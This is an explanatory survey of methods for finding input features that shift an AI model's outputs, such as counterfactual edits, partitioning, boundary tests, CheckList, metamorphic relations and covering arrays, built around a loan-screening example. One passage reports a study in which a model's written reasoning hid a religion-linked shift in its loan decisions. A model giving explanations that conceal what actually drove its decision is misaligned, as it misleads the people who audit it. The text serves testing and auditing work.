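# Finding the input patterns that change an AI model's output: methods and their coverage

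## What counts as an input pattern, and how large the search is

An AI model takes an input, such as a question, a document or an image, and returns an output. That output can depend on features of the input in ways that nobody intended or noticed. Such features include a phrase, a date format, an applicant's first name, or several of these at once. Auditors look for these dependencies to check whether a credit model treats applicants alike, and developers look for them to find out which wordings get past a chatbot's safeguards. The methods come from software testing, statistics and computer security, which often have different names for the same thing, so this section begins with definitions.

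An input pattern is a property that an input either has or lacks, such as "mentions a religion" or "is longer than 2,000 words". A combination of conditions, like "reports a low income and contains spelling mistakes", also counts as a single pattern. A vague property such as "sounds desperate" counts only once there is a rule or a judge to decide which inputs have it.

For example, a language model might screen loan applications. It receives a short form and a letter from the applicant and returns "approve" or "reject". A tester describes each application by five factors. A factor is one aspect of the input that the tester varies, and it has a finite list of values.

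| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Income band | low, lower middle, upper middle, high |
| Debt band | none, low, medium, high |
| Employment type | permanent, temporary, self-employed |
| Writing style of the letter | formal, casual, full of errors |
| Religious affiliation | mentioned, not mentioned |

These values make 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. The lender is imaginary, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in a real model. The study gave seven language models the role of loan officer and a set of 2,500 synthetic applications. For one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it compared versions of an application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its written reasoning rarely cited religion when the decision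 changed between versions. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection and a minor one in the approval, so reading its explanations would not have exposed the pattern.

The effect of a pattern is the change it makes in the output, or in how often an output occurs. In the loan case, it is the approval rate when the applications have the pattern minus the approval rate when the same applications lack it. This difference can miss changes that cancel out. If a sentence turned fifty rejections into approvals and fifty approvals into rejections, a hundred applicants would get a different answer, but the approval rate would stay the same. The statistical test that Arcuschin and colleagues used would also detect no effect, because it compares the two counts of flips.

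### Occurring together, causing, and being undesirable

Suppose the lender's log shows that the model approved 52% of the applications that mention a religion and 60% of the rest. On its own, the log shows only that mentioning a religion is correlated with rejection. The applicants who mention one might have lower incomes, for example. To claim that the mention causes rejections, a tester needs to know what the model would have returned for the same applications without it. Testers usually find out by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one property of an input and keeps the rest fixed, and then checking whether the output changes.

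Keeping the rest of the input fixed is difficult. Adding a sentence about church membership also makes the letter longer and perhaps more personal in tone. Length and tone are then confounds, meaning properties that change along with the one under test and may be the real cause of a change in output. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check their edits for such side effects, and the check removed 42% of their candidate patterns. Some models may also react to any edit, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the change in output after a targeted edit, such as swapping the applicant's gender, with the change after a harmless rewording. If the two changes are about equal, the tester cannot attribute the first to the gender swap.

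A word can affect a model's output without affecting the property the model is meant to predict, and people usually mean this when they call a feature spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts two words in film reviews. "Titanic" goes with positive reviews because collected reviews of famous films tend to be positive, but the word itself doesn't change the sentiment. "Not" does change the sentiment, and human readers rely on it too. A classifier trained on such reviews may use both words, in which case both affect its output.

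An experiment can measure an effect, but it can't settle whether the effect is undesirable. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions, and leave whoever runs the audit to judge whether the shift is undesirable. They found, for example, that two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. One lender might call that a defect, while another might argue that careful writing helps predict repayment, which it would then have to show.

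### Deductive, inductive and hybrid methods

A deductive method derives the relevant conditions from what is known about the task's rules, the input format or the model's own computation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed things that any reader of English has to handle, such as negation, and filled in templates to produce test sentences like "I didn't love the food." A commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of these negation tests. People can draw up such a list without data, but it contains only what they already knew to be relevant.

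An inductive method discovers patterns from observed inputs and outputs. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Counting how often each word occurs with each label shows that negation words are associated with the label "contradiction". The paid writers of the examples had tended to produce contradictions by negating the first sentence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that text from more natural settings does not have this association. Counting can find patterns that no one would have thought to list, but only if they occur in the data often enough to stand out.

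Hybrid methods propose candidates from prior knowledge and then use observed behaviour to select, test or extend them. Arcuschin and colleagues showed a language model 30 of the loan applications and had it suggest properties that might sway a decision. They then tested each suggestion by editing up to 2,500 applications. This identified English proficiency and formality of tone, neither of which a standard demographic audit would include. They acknowledge that properties the model does not suggest go untested.

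### Access and the oracle

The methods a tester can use depend on how much access the developer gives, which varies between developers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and examine its outputs. White-box access adds the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability that the model assigns to each word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and documentation. A tester who wants to count associations in the training data needs outside-the-box access, because white-box access doesn't include that data.

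The labels for levels of access are not fully standardised. Charnock and colleagues list a version of the model without its harmlessness training under black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box access. It is therefore better for a tester to record exactly what the developer has granted. Much testing is possible without looking inside the model. Behavioural tests, such as the negation tests, check a stated expectation about outputs.

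Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right, wrong or changed. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with a function that identifies leap years. The function returns "false" for 1900, and judging that answer requires a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For the loan model, judging whether a rejection was right requires a lending policy, or repayment records that may not exist. Counterfactual edits are appealing in large part because we can tell whether changing one sentence changed the decision just by comparing two outputs.

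The comparison is harder when the output is free text, because two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. Testers often have another language model, called a judge model, decide whether they agree. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as test oracles for ordinary software, point out that the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not what standard it is based on. The judge may be applying a written policy, criteria that a person supplied, or only what it learned in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reached verdicts without any specification of correct behaviour.

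Many language models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single changed decision may be due to chance. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) distinguishes an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts from several runs under the same conditions. Detecting an effect on how often an output occurs requires an aggregated oracle.

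### Why nobody can list the inputs

The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive in the setting under study. For a language model it consists of sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had run a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but too many would remain without them: if only 20 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be about 10^130 prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train models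 to search this space because trying every prompt is infeasible. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international certification body for software testers, states as a basic principle that testing everything is infeasible except in trivial cases.

Every method therefore lists classes of input and tries a few members of each. Each of the 288 combinations in the loan example is a class containing an enormous number of possible letters. ISTQB calls such classes equivalence partitions, on the assumption that the system will process all members of a class in the same way, so one test per class is enough.

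The assumption is doubtful for language models. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed only the place names in messages to airlines, which should not affect the sentiment, a commercial classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. They tested models from 2019, and current ones are far better at such tasks. But with any model, testing one letter per combination shows only how the model handled that letter, not how it would handle others in the same class.

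Grouping inputs into classes makes them manageable but still leaves many possible patterns. Any set of the 288 combinations defines a yes-or-no property, so there are 2^288, or about 5 × 10^86, patterns. Searches are usually limited to simple patterns that fix the value of one or more factors and leave the others free. There are (5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3) − 1 = 1,199 of these, and they leave out valid patterns such as "either a high debt or a casual letter, but not both".

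### What a coverage figure refers to

Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions, combinations or probable inputs that the tests have reached. ISTQB defines partition coverage as the number of partitions that at least one test exercises, divided by the number the tester has identified. The denominator depends on how someone has described the input space, so changing the description changes the coverage figure.

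In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured how many input combinations their existing simulation data covered for a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. They divided each quantity, such as relative altitude or time to closest approach, into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. Treating two of the five quantities as fixed reduced this to 192,000, of which the data reached 6,455, or 3.36%. They then removed the combinations that could not lead to a collision. That left 76,416, of which the same data reached 2,001, or 2.62%. The lower figure is more useful because it covers only combinations that could lead to a collision, and it came with a list of those still to test.

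The loan example has the same problem. Suppose a tester runs all 288 combinations, but every letter that mentions a religion mentions the majority one. Coverage is 100%. Splitting "mentioned" into "majority religion" and "minority religion" gives 432 combinations, and the same tests cover 67% of them. The first description left out the distinction between majority and minority religions, which is where Arcuschin and colleagues found a difference in Claude Sonnet 4.

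A coverage figure also depends on whether it counts combinations or applicants. If 90% of real applicants fell into 40 of the 288 combinations, testing those 40 would cover 14% of the combinations but 90% of the likely applicants. A covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once, aims to cover combinations. The unseen mass, the probability that the next input belongs to a category not yet observed, concerns coverage of applicants. Neither kind of coverage measures whether the outputs were acceptable. Stefani and colleagues stress that a bin counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, whatever the system did there.

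### What to settle before testing

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators write down what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. It mainly covers capability tests, but a search for input patterns needs the same preparation, starting with which outputs to record. For example, a tester who records only whether a model approves or rejects each applicant will not notice that some applicants get curter letters.

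The population of inputs also matters. It could be last year's applications, or anything an applicant might submit, including text written to manipulate the model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Likewise, if a tester measures an effect on 500 letters, the estimate for letters in general is more uncertain than the estimate for those 500.

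The number of pairs a tester needs depends largely on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the edit changes the decision in one pair in ten, counting changes in either direction. A tester then needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 7,850 for a 1-point effect. These figures are for a single pattern, but testing many patterns at once requires a stricter significance threshold and therefore more pairs.

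Access and budget limit the size of a search, and time can be the tightest part of the budget. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Even the small loan example takes 14,400 queries, with ten letters for each of the 288 combinations and five runs per letter. Extra runs are useful if the model's output varies on the same letter, but more letters are a better use of the queries if the output is steady on each letter and differs from letter to letter. NIST's statistical models estimate the two kinds of variation separately, so a small pilot can guide the split.

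## Deriving test conditions from the task and its rules

A tester with a written specification can list many of the test conditions before running the model. The specification might be a lending policy, a regulation, the instructions in a prompt or the layout of an input form. Software testers have standard ways of turning such documents into tests. ISTQB notes that these tests stay useful when a developer replaces the underlying system, because they depend only on the required behaviour.

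### Splitting each aspect into classes

The loan-screening model needs a policy to test against. A short one might have four rules, with approval for everyone they do not exclude:

1. Reject applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of income.
2. Reject applicants in the low income band whose debt payments exceed 20% of income.
3. Reject self-employed applicants who have traded for less than two years.
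4. Ignore the applicant's religion.

The tester first looks through the policy for every aspect of an application that should affect the decision or must not affect it. Rule 3 adds the number of years in business, which was not among the original five factors. Writing style comes from the input format rather than the policy, because every application includes a letter and letters differ in style.

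The next step is equivalence partitioning, which splits each aspect into classes whose members the model should treat alike. The classes of an aspect must not overlap or be empty. Rules 1 and 2 divide debt payments, as a whole-number percentage of income, into three classes: 0–20, 21–40 and above 40. A tester who suspects that the model treats debt-free applicants differently may put them in a fourth class.

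Some form entries are invalid, such as a negative percentage, an empty field or "about a third". ISTQB has testers group these into invalid classes and counts those classes in the coverage figure. An ordinary program usually rejects such an entry with an error message, but a language model will usually return a decision, so the tester has to ask the lender what the right response would be. If the lender's policy doesn't cover the entry, the tester has found a gap in the policy before running any tests.

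### Adding cases at the limits

Boundary-value analysis adds tests of the smallest and largest values in each class, along with the nearest neighbour of each in the adjoining class. For debt payments, these values are 0, 1, 20, 21, 40 and 41. A stricter version tests both neighbours of every boundary value, which adds 2, 19, 22, 39 and 42.

*Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) shows which errors the extra values catch, using a login name that must have at least six characters. A programmer could write the check for names that are too short with any of six comparison signs and with either 5 or 6 as the limit, which makes twelve versions, two of them correct. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of the ten wrong versions. Of the other two, one is exposed by testing length 4 and the other by testing length 7. The one that length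 4 exposes is "too short if the length equals 5", which gives the right result at 5 and 6 but accepts a name of four characters.

A boundary test is informative only if the two sides should produce different outputs. In the loan policy, the step from 20% to 21% changes the decision only for applicants with a low income, so a tester who tries it on a high earner learns little about where the model puts the limit. Hamburg and Roman describe a similar problem with a bank fee of 1% of the trade, but at least €1. Because the bank rounds to the nearest cent, the 1% rate and the €1 minimum both give €1.00 for trades just above and below €100. They test at €99.49 and €100.50 instead, where the two rules give different fees.

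The technique works only for values that have an order, such as debt payments, because unordered categories such as employment type have no limits to test. The tester also has to set the precision of the values first. If the form accepts decimals, 20.5% belongs to none of the four debt classes, and the tester has to redefine them.

*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports that, for ordinary programs, early studies cast doubt on whether partitioning or boundary tests did better than random inputs, while later ones found that boundary tests could detect more faults than either random testing or partitioning alone. The usual explanation is that programmers tend to misplace limits when they write them into code. A language model that reads the policy in its prompt has no coded limit, so it might start rejecting people at 35%, or at 40% only when the letter is badly written.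 It therefore makes sense to also test a few values from the middle of each class, with several letters at each value.

Parts of this work can now run automatically. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite regulatory rules as IF-THEN requirements. A test generator then applies partitioning and boundary-value analysis to the numeric inputs and lists every value of the others.

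### Arranging the classes in a tree

The classification tree method, which Klaus Grimm and Matthias Grochtmann developed in 1993, keeps the aspects and classes in order. The whole input is the root, each aspect is a branch, and the classes hang below their aspect. A class can have subclasses of its own. Years in business matter only for self-employed applicants, so that split hangs below "self-employed" and does not become a separate aspect. Written out as a table, the tree for the loan model looks like this:

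| Aspect | Classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Income band | low; lower middle; upper middle; high | rule 2 and the form |
| Debt payments | 0%; 1–20%; 21–40%; above 40% | rules 1 and 2 |
| Employment | permanent; temporary; self-employed under two years; self-employed two years or more | rule 3 and the form |
| Writing style | formal; casual; full of errors | the letter |
| Religion | not mentioned; majority religion; minority religion | rule 4 |

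A test case takes one class from every aspect, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 possible combinations. Since no aspect has more than four classes, four applications are enough to include every class at least once. ISTQB calls this Each Choice coverage. Those four applications might never pair a low income with debt payments of 21–40%, which would leave rule 2 untested, so testers have separate methods for combining several conditions. The tree doesn't show which aspects belong in it. Beginners tend to include too many, and each extra one multiplies the number of combinations.

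### CheckList: a grid for tasks without a rulebook

Many language tasks have no policy to read. Nobody has written down all the rules for deciding whether a customer's message is positive or negative. For such tasks Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList, the method behind the negation tests described earlier. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities that most language tasks require, and the starting list has ten:

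- vocabulary
- synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
- names of people and places
- fairness
- the order of events
- negation
- coreference, meaning which person or thing a pronoun refers to
- semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom
- logic, such as consistency between answers

The columns are three types of test:

| Test type | What the tester expects | Example from sentiment analysis |
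|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right answer on short, simple inputs | "The food is not poor." is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | The same output after an edit that should not matter | Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a complaint |
| Directional expectation | A change in a known direction, or none | Adding "You are lame." does not make a message more positive |

Not every cell needs a test, but an empty one prompts the tester to consider whether a test is missing. To produce many sentences from one idea, testers write templates with slots and list words for each slot. For example, the template "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)" can be filled with every combination of "didn't" or "can't say I", "love" or "like", and "food" or "flight", which gives sentences such as "I didn't love the food". A language model can suggest words for a slot, which the tester then sorts.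 For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret".

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
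| One person's name replaced by another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Negative phrase added, sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ordinary benchmarks had not exposed such problems. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but still failed simple negation tests.

The grid also revealed errors that depended on two conditions together, the profession and the person's gender. A reading-comprehension model received texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to answer who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the imbalance reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. Accuracy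 averaged over all the questions would have hidden this pattern.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether the grid helps other people find faults. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service came up with about 30 tests and, with help, implemented about 20. They found many new faults in a product that they and their customers had already tested heavily. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so the team may have found some of the faults just by concentrating on the task for five hours.

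A second study gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
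| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in faults found came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases about fortyfold but added less than one fault per person, a difference within the study's margins of error. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, though another person who rated them afterwards reached nearly the same totals. With six people in a group, the exact figures mean little. The main result, that people test more kinds of condition when given a list of them, is still plausible.

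### Writing the templates with language models

Later researchers have kept the approach of CheckList (2020) but tried to reduce the work it requires. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AutoTestForge* that an annotator writes five to seven templates an hour and that a full set takes between half a day and two days. Their tool uses language models to write the templates. Several other models then label the sentences, and a vote among them corrects labels that look wrong. The tests caught errors in 30.9% of cases for sentiment analysis and 34.6% for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, 10 to 20 percentage points more than earlier tools and datasets. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voting models share, so part of the measured error rate may come from wrong labels.

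In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) worked from likely errors to test templates. They had a language model write 100,000 sentences and picked out the 10,000 on which it disagreed most with the sentiment classifier under test. People then looked for recurring problems in these sentences and wrote templates based on them. One template produces sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A classifier with 92.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark was right on 10.2% of them. The method is a hybrid, but it produces a CheckList test that anyone can rerun.

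### Comparing outputs when nobody knows the right answer

Minimum functionality tests need a right answer for every input, whereas invariance and directional tests, like counterfactual edits, need only a comparison of two outputs. Software testers call the underlying expectation a metamorphic relation. It has the form

if R(x₁, x₂), then S(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are inputs, f is the model, R is a relation between the inputs and S is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The loan policy implies one: if two applications differ only in that the second has higher debt payments, the model must not reject the first and approve the second.

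The relation has to hold for the inputs being tested, and it is easy to misjudge whether it does when the inputs are language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) discusses the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should leave the output unchanged. The rule holds for question answering when "What's the tallest building?" becomes "What's the highest building?" But it fails for sentiment scoring when "The movie was great" becomes "The movie was superb", because "superb" is stronger praise and a higher score is reasonable. In a loan letter, a tool might replace "permanent contract" with "long-term contract". A lender could fairly treat a long-term contract as temporary work, so a changed decision would not show a fault.

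Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three language models, including a version of GPT-4. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little, as when a tool meant to add a typo turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms arose when the automatic comparison marked two answers as different though only their wording differed.

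The questions in this study also had known answers, so the relation's results could be compared with whether the model's original answers were right. In about 27% of tests, the relation held although the original answer was wrong, usually because the model gave a similar wrong answer to the edited input. In about 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Checking only the original answers against their labels would miss any fault in this second group, though some of these failures will be false alarms. Rerunning tests also matters, because only 62% of the tests that failed once failed in most of ten runs, and only 28% failed in all ten.

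If a model returns probabilities, the relations can come from probability theory, which leaves less room for argument about how the outputs should relate. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) contains 50 such relations for models that answer fixed-choice questions about a text. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.80 that a customer is asking for a refund, it should give about 0.20 that the customer is not. On average, 21 openly released models passed this test in only 7% of cases when the negated question used a fixed wording such as "Is it false that …?". The models did much better on another relation, with 19 of the 21 giving the same answer to a question whichever other questions were in the batch.

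Overall, the models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for consistency. A dummy model that ignores the text and assigns equal probability to every option scored 89.4, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Metamorphic tests can show that at least one of two answers is wrong, but passing them is not evidence that either is right.

### Deriving tests from a prompt

For many applications built on a language model, the only specification is the prompt. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, built a tool that derives tests from it. One of their examples is a prompt that supplies a sentence and a word from it and asks for the word's part of speech, with nothing in the answer except a tag from a given list. The tool works in five steps:

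1. A language model extracts a description of valid input. Here the input must be a sentence and a single word that occurs in it.
2. It extracts rules for the output, such as "return only the tag" and "return 'Unknown' if no listed tag fits".
3. It reverses each rule, for example into "return the tag and its full name".
4. It writes test inputs for every rule and every reversed rule. The reversed rules lead it to inputs that might tempt a model into breaking the original, such as the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.
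5. The model under test answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer obeys the prompt.

For the loan model, a prompt might require the answer to be only "approve" or "reject". Reversing that rule would allow a conditional approval, which suggests testing the model on an application just over the debt limit, with a letter that offers a guarantor.

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models: gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. For comparison, they had the same language model write tests directly from the prompt, with detailed instructions to make the tests varied and demanding. PromptPex's tests led to more rule-breaking answers on all four models. The difference was clearest on gpt-oss, the strongest model, which rarely broke the rules on the comparison tests. Tests from reversed rules also produced more failures than tests from the original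 rules. The researchers ran each test only once per model.

The judge model receives the prompt and the answer but not the input, so a model that labels a verb as a noun still passes if it returns only the tag. The tests therefore measure whether the output has the stated form. To check whether it is correct, someone has to supply the right answers separately.

The method also depends on how well the tool extracts the rules. A judge model found that on average 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Some of the others filled gaps in the prompt, such as how to sort a news article that fits two categories. To check for missing rules, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each prompt from its extracted rules and compared the failure rates of the two versions, which had a cosine similarity of 96.8%. This is weak evidence that the rules were complete, because cosine similarity is high for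 any two sets of rates that rise and fall together, even if one set is much larger.

Two later tools do the same for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) extracts only explicit rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the user's request, and checks records of the agent's actions against them. *AgenTest* (2026) adds rules that a language model infers from general knowledge of the business. It also divides the instructions into passages and checks each passage that no extracted rule cites for rules the first pass missed. This gives the tester a rough form of coverage for the text of the prompt, but not for the inputs.

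### Limits of a derived list, and the case for one

A derived list holds only what someone thought to name, so two teams can produce different lists for the same task. The Microsoft team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou", which Ribeiro and colleagues had not thought of for the same task. The loan policy does not cover whether the letter names a guarantor or mentions an illness, so a tester who works from the policy will not vary either. For ordinary programs, a tester can measure how much of the code the tests have run. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that such measures do not capture the range of what a language model can do with text.

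The model may also treat inputs differently within a class that the tester regards as uniform, as the commercial classifier did with place names. Zhao and colleagues tested a small sentiment model, DistilBERT, on two wordings of the same positive judgement, both in the class "negated negative word". It was right on 38.3% of sentences like "I don't find anything awful to say about this book", but on only 5.9% of those that began "I am unable to find anything awful". Testing several wordings per class reduces the risk of missing such differences but can't remove it, because the tester doesn't know in advance which wordings the model will treat differently.

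Templates can also produce unnatural text. Xing and colleagues give the example of a template that yields "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." A model may fail on such a sentence but handle real customers' messages well, or the reverse. Xing and colleagues have the language model score its own templates for fluency and keep only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10, but this relies on the model's judgement of what sounds natural. Invariance and directional tests are less prone to this problem because they can start from real messages and change one detail.

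A failed test of this kind is easy to interpret. If a model approves an applicant with debt payments of 41%, the tester knows which rule it broke, whereas a drop in average accuracy doesn't reveal the cause. Developers can also run the same tests on every new version of a model or prompt to see which failures have disappeared and which are new.

Derived tests also cover cases that are rare in recorded data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their classifiers failed on sentences that turn from criticism to praise because film critics more often turn from praise to criticism. The training data would then contain few sentences of the first kind. They generated 4,814 such sentences from a single template. A lender's log might contain no self-employed applicant with exactly two years in business and debt payments of exactly 40%, but a tester can write fifty such applications in an afternoon.

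## Testing combinations of conditions

A set of tests that includes every class at least once can still miss pairs that matter, such as low income with 21–40% debt payments in the lender's second rule. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, selects a small set of tests that contains every combination of classes up to a chosen size.

### Covering every pair

Testers write t for the number of factors in a combination. "Low income and high debt" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and adding "self-employed" makes it a triple. The five factors in the original loan table have 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 values. Income and debt form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and income and employment form 12. The ten pairings of factors give 101 pairs of values in all.

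The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of valid t-way combinations that occur in it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where D is the set of tests, Dₜ contains the t-way value combinations that occur in D, Uₜ contains all the valid ones, and the bars count the members of each set. A combination is valid if it can occur in practice.

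Each application contains ten pairs of values, one for each pair of factors, so a few applications can cover many pairs. A covering array is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. For the loan model, 16 of the 288 full combinations are enough to cover every pair. At least 16 are needed because each application contains only one of the 16 income–debt pairs. In the array below, each cell is one application, and "yes" means that the letter mentions a religion.

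| Income | No debt | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | permanent, formal, yes | temporary, errors, no | self-employed, casual, yes | permanent, casual, no |
| Lower middle | temporary, casual, yes | permanent, casual, no | permanent, errors, yes | self-employed, formal, no |
| Upper middle | self-employed, errors, no | permanent, formal, yes | permanent, casual, no | temporary, casual, yes |
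| High | permanent, casual, no | self-employed, casual, yes | temporary, formal, no | permanent, errors, yes |

Covering combinations of t factors, rather than testing every full combination, saves more tests as the number of factors grows. According to NIST, the number of tests is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors with v values each, so extra factors add few tests, but extra values or a higher t add many. Ten on-off factors have 1,024 combinations, yet Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give an array of six tests that covers every pair. By the formula they cite, 22 on-off factors need only eight tests. *Imperative Interference* (2026) uses a pairwise array to leave out pairs of the 22 instruction blocks in a chatbot's standing prompt and see which blocks affect each other. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault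 Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, for which about 180 tests cover every pair, but covering every 4-way combination takes about 20,000.

Testers can also measure the coverage of tests they already have. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests without combinations in mind, but for 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every combination of values. This measure differs from the formula above, and the two results can be far apart. In an example from *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), four tests of four on-off variables contain 19 of the 24 value pairs (79%), but only two of the six pairs of variables have all their value pairs covered (33%).

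### What pairwise tests miss

The 16 applications in the array cover 153 of the 314 possible triples, or 49%. Debt, employment and religion form 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 triples, and each application contains one of them, so 16 applications cover at most 16 of the 24. This array never combines high debt, self-employment and a mention of religion. If the model treated self-employed applicants with high debt unfairly only when they mentioned a religion, all 16 tests could pass. Covering every triple takes at least 48 tests, because income, debt and employment alone form 48 triples.

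*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) tested how three common parts of a prompt combine. The study varied the output format (free, JSON or XML), the role given to the model (none, developer or senior expert) and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme), and ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems. On GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the combination of JSON, the senior expert role and moderate urgency scored 12.2 percentage points lower than the sum of the three separate effects would predict. The newer GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern.

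It doesn't follow that pairwise tests would have missed the drop. Jadhav and colleagues subtract only the separate effects of the three parts, so their figure also includes whatever JSON and the expert role do as a pair. To isolate the three-way effect, one would compute

Y₁₂₃ − Y₁₂ − Y₁₃ − Y₂₃ + Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ − Y₀,

where Y is the score, the subscripts list the parts present in the prompt, and Y₀ is the score with none of them. Their result does show that testing one part at a time can be misleading.

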